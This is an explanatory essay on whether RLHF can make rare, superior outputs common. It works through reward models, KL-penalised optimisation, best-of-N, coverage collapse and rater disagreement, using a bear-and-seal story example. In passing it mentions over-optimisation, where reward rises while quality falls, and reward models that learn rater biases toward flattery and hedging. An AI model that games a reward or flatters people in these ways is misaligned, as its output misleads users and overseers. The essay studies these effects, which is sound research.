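# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback reward rare but superior outputs, or does it mainly amplify rater preferences?

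## How does human feedback train a model, and what would count as exceeding the source?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. People choose which outputs they prefer, a second model learns to give outputs numerical scores that predict those choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, but it began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.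 The hope that RLHF can make a language model better than the people who train it also depends on people recognising good outputs that they could not produce themselves.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on bulk text. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside two other methods, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The latter suits tasks where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. No program can check whether a short story is good, so fiction is a useful test of what human preference alone can do.

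### From a request to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the prompts behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. A user requests a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people who compare or score a model's outputs.

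Training starts with demonstrations. Raters write answers of their own, and a model that has so far learned only to predict text trains to imitate them; Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. The result is the base model, the one from which preference training sets out. (Many writers keep that name for the model before it has seen any demonstrations.)

The base model then writes several stories for the same request. It picks each word at random, using the probabilities it has learned, so the stories differ. Story A is competent and familiar, with the animals sharing a picnic and learning the value of friendship. Story B rambles. Story C leaves out the bear's return home. Story D is odd and very good. The seal narrates it, waiting all winter for a friend without knowing that the friend is hibernating.

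Raters now rank the stories. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at a time, because ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. Lambert points out that a winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, so it may not be good. A rater who sees only B and C has to choose a weak story.

The comparisons train the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Engineers usually build it from the base model by replacing the last layer. To connect its numbers with human choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model:

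P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Dividing through by the numerator leaves a logistic function of r(A) − r(B), so the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that raters prefer A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made.

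Since only gaps between rewards matter, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the raters' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. A positive reward therefore means, roughly, that the reward model scores an answer above typical human work. A Bradley-Terry reward measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, not how much better the answer is. If 95% of raters reject a story for one clumsy sentence, the gap is about 3, while a masterpiece that 60% of them prefer to a routine story leads by only about 0.4.

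### From a reward to a new model

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression, x is the request and y is an answer. The model in training is π and the base model is π₀, and each assigns a probability to every possible answer. E is the average over answers that π generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over answers that π generates, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the base model.

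*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best strategy is to put all probability on the single top-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. For example, every request for a story about a bear and a seal would get the same story.

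With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact ideal solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so each answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Actual training only approximates this update.

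Invented numbers show the formula at work. Let the four stories be the only possible answers, and let β be 1.

| Story | Base probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, competent and familiar | 60% | 1 | 75% |
| B, rambling | 30% | 0 | 14% |
| C, no return home | 9% | −1 | 2% |
| D, odd and very good | 1% | 3 | 9% |

Story D gains most in proportion, more than ninefold, and story A remains the usual answer by a wide margin.

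A simpler procedure, best-of-N, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the chosen answer earns a higher reward than a fresh answer from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. This is because each of N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best, and ties can only lower the figure. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), no method that moves equally far from the base model, measured by KL divergence, can improve on best-of-N's win rate under the same reward by as much as one percentage point.

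*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same ideal solution without a separate reward model. DPO rewrites the reward in terms of π and π₀ and puts that into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. It then trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. DPO depends on those choices just as much, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), an analysis of what rater judgements are for, extends nearly all of its argument to DPO.

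### Better than which source?

The claim that RLHF produces answers "better than the source" can mean four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The easiest standard to beat is the base model's average answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred InstructGPT to its demonstration-trained baseline in about 73% of comparisons, which is the rate a reward gap of 1 would give on a single request. That is a solid improvement, but by the N/(N+1) rule, picking the best of three baseline answers would do about as well if whoever picked always agreed with whoever judged afterwards.

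A stricter standard is therefore the best of many samples from the base model. A model that reliably writes story D helps its users, because the base model writes a story like that only once in a hundred samples. But a patient person could have found the same story by sampling the base model a few hundred times. To exceed this standard, the trained model must produce an answer that no practical number of base-model samples would contain. A claim that it has done so means little unless someone states that number and who selected the best sample.

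A model can also be compared with the human writing it learned from, and exceeding the average of that writing is again different from exceeding the best. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to lean toward the "(potentially rare) high-quality coding ability present in its training data", which would put it above the typical programmer in the data and level with the best. Stiennon and colleagues tested models against human writing directly, using summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. The human summaries were not the work of professional editors.

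The most ambitious standard is for a model to write better than its raters could. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, argues that a model that imitates demonstrations can do no better than the most skilled people who wrote them. It argues that learning from comparisons does not have this limit, because people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise art. The report hypothesises that RLHF is fundamentally what drives the superior writing of language models. However, the shift it illustrates at this point is the steady removal of the worst answers, which can raise a model's average a long way without improving its best answers.

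All four standards also need a measure of quality, and rater preference is only one candidate. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Ouyang and colleagues therefore reported truthfulness separately from preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. They also give an example where training on preferences probably made the answer worse. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected this happened because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and raters may have rewarded hedging instead.

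Judged quality is what raters prefer, and confirmed quality is what some other measure supports, such as a fact check, a working program or the verdict of experts who had no part in the training. For the bear and the seal, little can be confirmed. One can check that the bear goes home, but anything more depends on the judgment of other readers, perhaps better or more patient ones, so claims about fiction will stay less certain than claims about code.

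### Two positions and four conditions

On one view, RLHF is a search for excellent outputs. The base model has learned from a vast range of human writing, good and bad, and can produce more good work than it usually does. Raters don't need to know how to write story D, only to prefer it when it appears. Lambert calls it "far easier" to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Optimisation then makes the preferred kind of story common. Repeated rounds, with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, could make its work better than anything in the demonstrations.

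The opposing view starts from the fact that the reward model learns the choices of particular people under particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned the model to a small group of paid raters and, through the written guidelines, to the researchers themselves. Whatever sways those raters affects the reward, even if it has nothing to do with merit. Lambert lists preferences for flattery, length and certain kinds of formatting among the biases that pass easily from preference data into the finished model. On this account, RLHF yields a more polished and agreeable version of what people already like, and story D may be lost.

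Both sides can accept the formulas above. With a reward of 3, story D rose from 1% to 9%. If raters dislike its strange narrator and it earns a reward of 0 instead, the same calculation cuts it from 1% to 0.5% and raises story A to 83%. The two sides disagree about what happens to a rare, better answer in the training pipeline, where it must meet four conditions.

- **It is sampled.** Training can reinforce only what the model produces, and raters can compare only what they see. An answer with a 1% chance turns up in about 4% of batches of four and 9% of batches of nine.
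- **Raters recognise it.** They have to see that it is better, and to choose it even though it is unfamiliar. Typicality bias, a preference for conventional text when other merits are equal, would work against story D here.
- **The reward model scores it correctly.** Because such answers seldom reach the raters, the score will usually be a guess from comparisons of more ordinary stories.
- **Optimisation keeps it.** A large β can leave the answer rare however well it scores. A small one invites over-optimisation, in which the reward goes on rising while true quality falls, and story D can then lose its place to a worse story with a higher score.

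## Can an answer the model almost never gives become its usual one?

Even if raters recognise the best answer and the reward model gives it the highest score, the model still has to produce that answer at least occasionally, and training has to make it common. This is much harder in actual training than the formula for the ideal solution suggests.

### How large a lead does a rare answer need?

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β). Take a class of answers, such as stories narrated by the seal, that makes up a fraction p of what the base model writes. Let every answer in the class have the same reward, and let every other answer have a reward lower by Δ. After ideal training, the odds of getting an answer from the class are

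π(class) / π(rest) = [p / (1 − p)] · exp(Δ/β)

The class reaches half of all outputs when these odds equal 1. Taking logarithms gives the break-even lead:

Δ = β · ln((1 − p)/p)

The Bradley-Terry model converts that lead into the share of comparisons that the rare answer has to win against an ordinary one.

| Base probability of the class | Lead needed at β = 1 | Share of comparisons won | Lead needed at β = 0.1 | Share of comparisons won |
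|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.60 | 99% | 0.46 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | 99.99% | 0.92 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 99.9999% | 1.38 | 80% |

Because of the logarithm, making a class a hundred times rarer adds only about 4.6β to the lead it needs. At β = 0.1, an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts can become its usual answer if raters prefer it four times out of five. At β = 1, raters would have to prefer it almost unanimously, which is why story D, the odd and very good one, stayed at 9% in the earlier example. With the same rewards and any β below about 0.49, story D would have become more common than the familiar story A.

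The change is also abrupt. At β = 0.1, each additional 0.23 of reward multiplies the odds by ten. A class that starts at 1 in 10,000 outputs rises to 9% with a reward lead of 0.69, 50% with a lead of 0.92 and 91% with a lead of 1.15. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) derives the same trade-off between rarity and reward for two individual answers, and uses it to explain why reward training can seem to change a model's behaviour suddenly.

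The other answers will not all have the same reward, and with a small β the rare class competes mainly with the best of them. If one ordinary answer in a hundred is polished, with a reward 0.8 above the rest, the class that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a lead of 1.26 over a typical answer instead of 0.92. That is still only 0.46 above the polished answers, which means raters would prefer the rare answer to a polished one 61% of the time.

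Rarity alone is therefore a weak obstacle in the ideal solution. But the formula assigns a new probability to every possible answer, including those nobody has ever sampled, and a training run has no list of all possible answers to work from.

### Finding the answer in the first place

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm for reinforcement learning, makes each sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward. PPO and GRPO, the most common algorithms in language-model training, build on this method. In all of them, an answer that is not sampled receives no reward, however high its reward would have been.

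If an answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 64 samples has a 0.6% chance of containing it, and a set of 6,400 has a 47% chance. At 1 in a million, even 6,400 samples have only a 0.6% chance.

Training runs usually draw far fewer answers than that to any one request. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew eight answers to each of 128 problems at every step of their controlled experiments. With eight draws, a 1-in-10,000 answer to a particular problem appears 0.08% of the times that problem comes up. If each of the 128 problems has an equally rare best answer, the batch of 1,024 contains at least one of them about 10% of the time. The model uses the same parameters for every request, so if these rare answers have something in common, learning from one can raise the chance of others.

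Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a measure of how hard this search is. They define the coverage of a model π as

C(π) = E[1 / π(Y*(x) | x)]

where Y*(x) is the set of answers to request x that earn the highest possible reward, and E averages over requests. For a single request, 1/π(Y*(x) | x) is the number of samples one expects to draw before a best answer appears. A small C therefore means good coverage. Hard requests dominate the average. If half of all requests have a best answer with probability 1/2 and the other half have one with probability 1 in 10,000, C is 5,001.

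The base model's coverage determines how well best-of-N performs. If N answers are drawn from the base model, the probability that none of them is a best answer is at most C/N, where C is the coverage coefficient, so a few times C samples are usually enough to find one. The amount of reinforcement learning needed on the same reward may not depend on the base model's coverage in this way, because reinforcement learning samples from a model that changes with every step, while best-of-N keeps sampling from the base model.

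### How training can lose the best answer

Huang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training can drive the probability of the best answers towards zero while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. They also simulate a small case that shows how it happens.

A request has one superb answer with reward 1 and base probability 1/16, and one decent answer with reward 0.8 and base probability 1/3. A hundred worthless answers with reward 0 share the remaining probability, which makes the average reward 0.33. Every answer has a logit, a raw number that the model converts into a probability. At the start of training, the exact gradient changes the logit of answer i in proportion to

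π(i) · (r(i) − average reward)

For the superb answer, this comes to 0.0625 × 0.67, or about 0.04. For the decent answer, it is 0.33 × 0.47, or about 0.16. The decent answer's logit therefore rises almost four times as fast, despite its lower reward, because it was more common to begin with. Both gain on the worthless answers, so the average reward rises, but the decent answer gains so much that the superb answer's probability falls from the first step.

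Later the decent answer takes over almost completely and the average reward approaches 0.8. The superb answer still beats the average by 0.2, but the gradient multiplies that advantage by the answer's probability, which is now very small, so training barely raises it. In the ideal solution, how much an answer gains relative to the others depends only on reward, so the superb answer gains on all of them. Gradient training aims for the same solution, but its updates favour answers that are already common.

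The theorem shows how extreme the effect can be. For any tolerance ε up to 1/64, Huang and colleagues construct a request whose best answer has reward 1 and base probability 1/6. A runner-up has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3, and the other answers are worthless. Coverage is excellent, since 26 samples from the base model would contain the best answer more than 99% of the time. Yet before REINFORCE settles within ε of the highest possible average reward, the best answer's probability must fall to around exp(−1/(4√ε)), and the number of training steps needed is at least proportional to the inverse of that probability. With ε = 0.0001, the probability drops below one in ten billion. The proof uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling doesn't cause the drop.

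A KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model, where the best answer was easy to find, but it doesn't prevent this failure because its weight, β, has to be small. In this construction, β can be at most about 2.2ε, or the penalty itself would keep the model from getting within ε of the best average reward. When an answer's probability falls to a tenth of its base value, the penalty raises its effective reward by only 2.3β, and the gradient multiplies that increase by the answer's reduced probability. Coverage has therefore already collapsed by the time the penalty has much effect. Huang and colleagues add that online versions of DPO, which draw fresh answers during training but keep the base model as a fixed reference, are prone to the same failure.

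Their remedy is to reset the reference. Training runs for a while with a strong penalty for moving away from the current reference, then makes the latest model the new reference and starts again. If training solved each round exactly, the model after t rounds would be

π_t(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.1. But each round requires only a small change to the model, so the gradient is less likely to lead training in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues prove that if training solves every round accurately enough, then for most requests every intermediate model gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did.

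In their simulation of the superb and the decent answer, REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. It took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and 520 when it was reset every 10. The training procedures for the DeepSeek and Kimi language models reset their references, although many others keep the reference fixed or drop the penalty.

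Even with resets, finding rare answers takes many samples. In the proofs, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of C, as in the break-even formula, but the number of samples grows in proportion to C. A best answer that is a hundred times rarer therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many samples to find.

The collapse theorem also describes a worst case. The best answer starts with a probability of one in six, so the theorem is about losing a fairly common answer rather than finding a rare one. Training with exact gradients eventually recovers after a very long stall, though a real run that draws a few thousand samples might never see the answer again. The theorem's numerical bound guarantees nothing at ε = 0.01 and begins to matter only near 0.001, where the runner-up is worse by just 0.003, which few users would notice. The simulation gives more reason for concern, because training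 stalled for thousands of steps even with a gap of 0.2. The guarantees for complete training algorithms with resets mostly cover simplified models that adjust one layer of weights over fixed features. Huang and colleagues expect the lesson to apply more widely, but they have not proved it for full language models.

### Does training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

If training can reinforce only the outputs a model samples, it may never teach the model to do anything the base model couldn't. Researchers have debated this mostly for training with verifiable rewards, which involves no raters.

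Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation, which the argument often conflates. Elicitation makes a model more reliable at things it could already produce, while creation brings new things within its reach. They draw the line at the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Strict possibility would not separate the two, because a language model gives some probability to almost any string of text. An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples is accessible with a budget of 50,000 samples but not with a budget of ten.

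Yue and colleagues measured this with a score called pass@k. They let a model attempt each problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With k = 1 the score measures ordinary reliability. With k in the hundreds it approximates everything the model can reach. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. (For the last two the starting models had already had some instruction training.)

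The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one try, but fewer with many. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 tries. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on each try would solve about 5% of the problems with one try and 99.9% with 128. A trained model that always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the others would score 60% with any number of tries.

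Training had a milder effect than turning rare answers into usual ones. In one run, the model's success rate with a single try on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its success rate within 256 tries steadily declined. Nearly all the competition problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. Training also fell far short of making the correct answers within the base model's reach the usual ones. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' success rate with one try remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's rate within 256 tries.

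These models beat the base model's average answer but fell short of the best of its many samples. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty for KL divergence from the base model, the score with one try hardly changed, but the score with 128 tries became much worse. This fits Huang and colleagues' account of why a fixed reference gives little protection.

A model with hundreds of tries may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest problems that the base model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The evidence that the base model already assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions is weaker, because it comes from samples on only two problems.

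The more serious limitation is the amount and kind of training. Yue and colleagues used open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters available in early 2025. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly but didn't change the outcome, and they left open whether much larger training runs could produce a model that overtakes the base model.

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, explored that possibility with prolonged training, which its full title claims "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Huang and colleagues, the ProRL team found that a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model could come to dominate training and slow progress, so they reset the reference periodically. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues almost in their own words, claiming that training on tasks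 arranged by difficulty can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

Theory gives some support to both sides. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies simplified language models in which each request has a single correct answer, N tokens long (tokens are the units of text a model writes one at a time). If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a form of policy gradient can make it do so reliably after a manageable number of scored attempts, which grows roughly as 1/α.

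Where the base model does little better than chance, they prove that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, which they call the base model barrier. With ten options for each token, a random guess at a 20-token answer has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right. Better optimisation cannot remove the barrier in general, because in the worst case it applies to any method that learns only from whether the final answer is right.

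A model can overcome this barrier when the reward carries more information. If a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is still on course, finding the next token takes ten guesses on average, and the whole 20-token answer takes about 200. In an experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, correct answers that started with a probability near zero stayed there when only the final answer earned a reward, but became more likely with step-by-step rewards. Training on easier problems first could have a similar effect if success on them raises the chance of solving harder ones.

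Information can also come from another model. Yue and colleagues tested distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger one, and found that the distilled model beat its base model at every number of tries. So there is good evidence for the narrow sceptical claim that, at moderate scale, rewarding only final answers mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. This evidence does not establish the broader claim that reinforcement learning can never create an ability.

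### What carries over to human feedback?

The break-even formula and the sampling odds apply to any reward, including one learned from people or one that is mistaken. A 72% preference would make a rare flaw usual as readily as a rare merit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows in an economic model of RLHF how the same exponential reweighting can amplify a misaligned reward.

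Human feedback also makes the sampling problem occur twice, first among the answers that raters compare and again during optimisation, when the reward model can score large numbers of answers with little compute. Raters who ranked nine answers to each of 10,000 requests would see only about nine answers of a kind that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. Since raters often disagree, some of those nine would lose their comparisons.

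Coverage collapse may be a greater risk with human preferences than with right-or-wrong marking. When a program marks answers to a single request as simply right or wrong, the average reward equals the probability of a correct answer, so raising one raises the other. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed must therefore have other causes as well, perhaps small samples and interference between problems that share the same parameters. A reward model gives graded scores, so an answer can score well without being the best, and the collapse requires such a runner-up. Story A, which is competent and common, could be the runner-up to story D.

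The measurements of Yue and colleagues are harder to apply to fiction. No program can tell whether one of 256 stories about a bear and a seal is a masterpiece, so repeating the experiment would require readers to judge all 256, for many requests and for both models. RLHF probably also mainly raises the frequency of what the base model can already write, because it uses the same family of algorithms and often keeps the model close to a fixed reference model. But this inference comes from results in mathematics and code, and it may not hold for fiction.

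Graded scores can make it much easier for training to reach some answers that the model almost never gives. Suppose a masterpiece needs six strengths, and each appears independently in one in ten of the base model's stories. All six would then occur together in one story in a million, so training that rewarded only masterpieces would almost never have anything to reinforce. But about 64% of batches of 64 stories would contain at least one story with three or more of the strengths. If raters prefer that story to the others in its batch, training makes such stories more common, and the next batch tends to be better. After several rounds, the model may regularly write stories that the base model would not have produced in any practical number of samples.

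Training can follow this route only if each step looks like an improvement. Li and Liu call the opposite case a barrier, in which the model can reach a good answer only through a series of unlikely intermediate ones. A story that only half commits to a hibernating friend and a waiting narrator may be more confusing than a plain story about a picnic. If raters choose the picnic story, even if they judge the two stories in front of them well, training moves the model away from story D before anyone has seen it.

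## How consistent are raters, and what does their disagreement do to the reward?

When story D does reach the raters, its reward depends on how often they choose it. Two raters who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. Careless errors, shared mistakes and real differences of taste each affect a rare answer's reward differently.

### How often do raters agree?

The best-known agreement rates, from 2020 to 2022, come from raters who were selected and trained in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues trained raters to compare summaries, gave them feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant whose crowdworkers mostly used their own sense of what was helpful. Anthropic chose them for their writing quality rather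 than for agreement with anyone. InstructGPT's raters passed a screening test that, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), favoured people who agreed with the researchers.

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, 2020 | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summarisation, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% |
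| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters with each other | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters with each other | 77% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Anthropic's 63% doesn't measure agreement among its crowdworkers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 72% for summaries. InstructGPT's unscreened raters, who supplied none of the training data, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones did.

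*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses individually rather than choose between two. Each response received about five assessments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32. OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the workers' average, so it predicted the group better than a typical member did.

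You can't tell from an agreement rate why raters disagree. Suppose all raters would choose the same answer if they paid attention, but 30% of labels are coin flips. The better answer then gets 85% of the labels, and two raters agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 15% of raters prefer the other answer. Two raters again agree about 75% of the time.

### Does each rater have a preference to report?

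Asking the same person twice helps separate error from taste. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have spent years improving how they process raters' responses without checking whether those responses express preferences at all. They distinguish four types of response, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies.

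A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real preference but answers because the task requires it. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference is a judgement the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral chatbot reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task itself, as when a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. Genuine preferences tend to persist over time, survive changes of wording and predict what people choose.

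These ideas come from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to a political question had little relation to the answers they had given to the same question months earlier. Psychologists later found that people may choose one option over another yet give the rejected option the higher numerical rating. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites a similar finding in RLHF, that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings.

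Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in PRISM by searching for nearly identical exchanges that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%, although the rate was 55% in a check that counted far more pairs. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, so some of the other score differences may have been justified. Under the strictest test, which required the same prompt, reply and model, 44 cases remained. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

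Those proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because all 44 cases were inconsistent ones. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. But all four cases in which a user had asked for a piece of work, such as a story or code, were classified as constructed preferences. In one of them, a user asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings and received advice on writing a cookbook. The same rater scored this reply 100 one time and 50 another.

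Their second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by 15 points or less 71% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for the same sabotage.

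Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistency affects a group's verdict. They compared the spread of each rater's scores within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread in random samples of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts. (An appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does, but doesn't derive the percentage.)

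The choice of raters can therefore change what a model learns to treat as harmful. But the consistent raters aren't necessarily right. Requests on one topic can differ greatly in harm, so a rater who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones might look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

Harm ratings are also only a loose guide to judgements of quality. They depend on moral views, and PluriHarms raters score one request at a time. When a rater compares two stories side by side, a generous mood is likely to raise their opinion of both, so much of that variation cancels out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse answers probably reflect stable preferences. The choice between story A and story D is less clear, because a rater may choose A when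 thinking about charm and D a week later when thinking about originality.

### Random error shrinks a rare answer's lead

Suppose a fraction c of labels are coin flips. If attentive raters prefer the better answer with probability p, the share of labels in its favour is

(1 − c) · p + c/2

If raters choose by coin flip 30% of the time, a 90% preference for the better answer appears as 78%. The Bradley-Terry model then gives that answer a reward lead of 1.27 instead of 2.20. By the break-even formula with β = 0.1, a lead of 2.20 could make an answer with a base probability of 1 in 3.5 billion as common as all the others combined. With a lead of 1.27, the answer would need a base probability of at least 1 in 310,000.

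| True preference | True lead | Preference with 30% coin flips | Lead with coin flips | Break-even rarity, true lead | Break-even rarity with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 18 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 67.5% | 0.73 | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 310,000 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 1 in 90 billion billion | 1 in 20 million |

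The largest leads, which rare answers need most, shrink by the greatest proportion. If raters choose by coin flip 30% of the time, even a unanimous preference appears as 85%, a lead of only 1.73. A 1-in-100 answer needs a lead of 4.60 at β = 1, so no preference in direct comparisons would be strong enough. Comparisons with intermediate answers can widen the lead, because leads add up along a chain of comparisons, but the coin flips shrink each of those leads too.

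Collecting more labels doesn't restore the better answer's lead. With ten labels on a pair, the better answer could easily get 60% or 90% of them, while with ten thousand its share will be very close to 78%, not the 90% that attentive raters would give it. Extra labels reduce only the sampling error, and even that is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating an evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 labels on one pair. Public datasets usually have one label per pair. Researchers who knew what fraction of the labels were coin flips could work backwards from 78% to 90%, but to estimate that fraction they would have to show raters the same pairs again.

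Taking a majority vote on each pair enlarges the lead. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority choice of three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. In the example above, a majority of three would favour the better answer 88% of the time. But voting also exaggerates close preferences. If raters split 60 to 40 purely on taste, a vote of three makes the split 65 to 35, because voting reduces the influence of minority tastes as well as careless mistakes.

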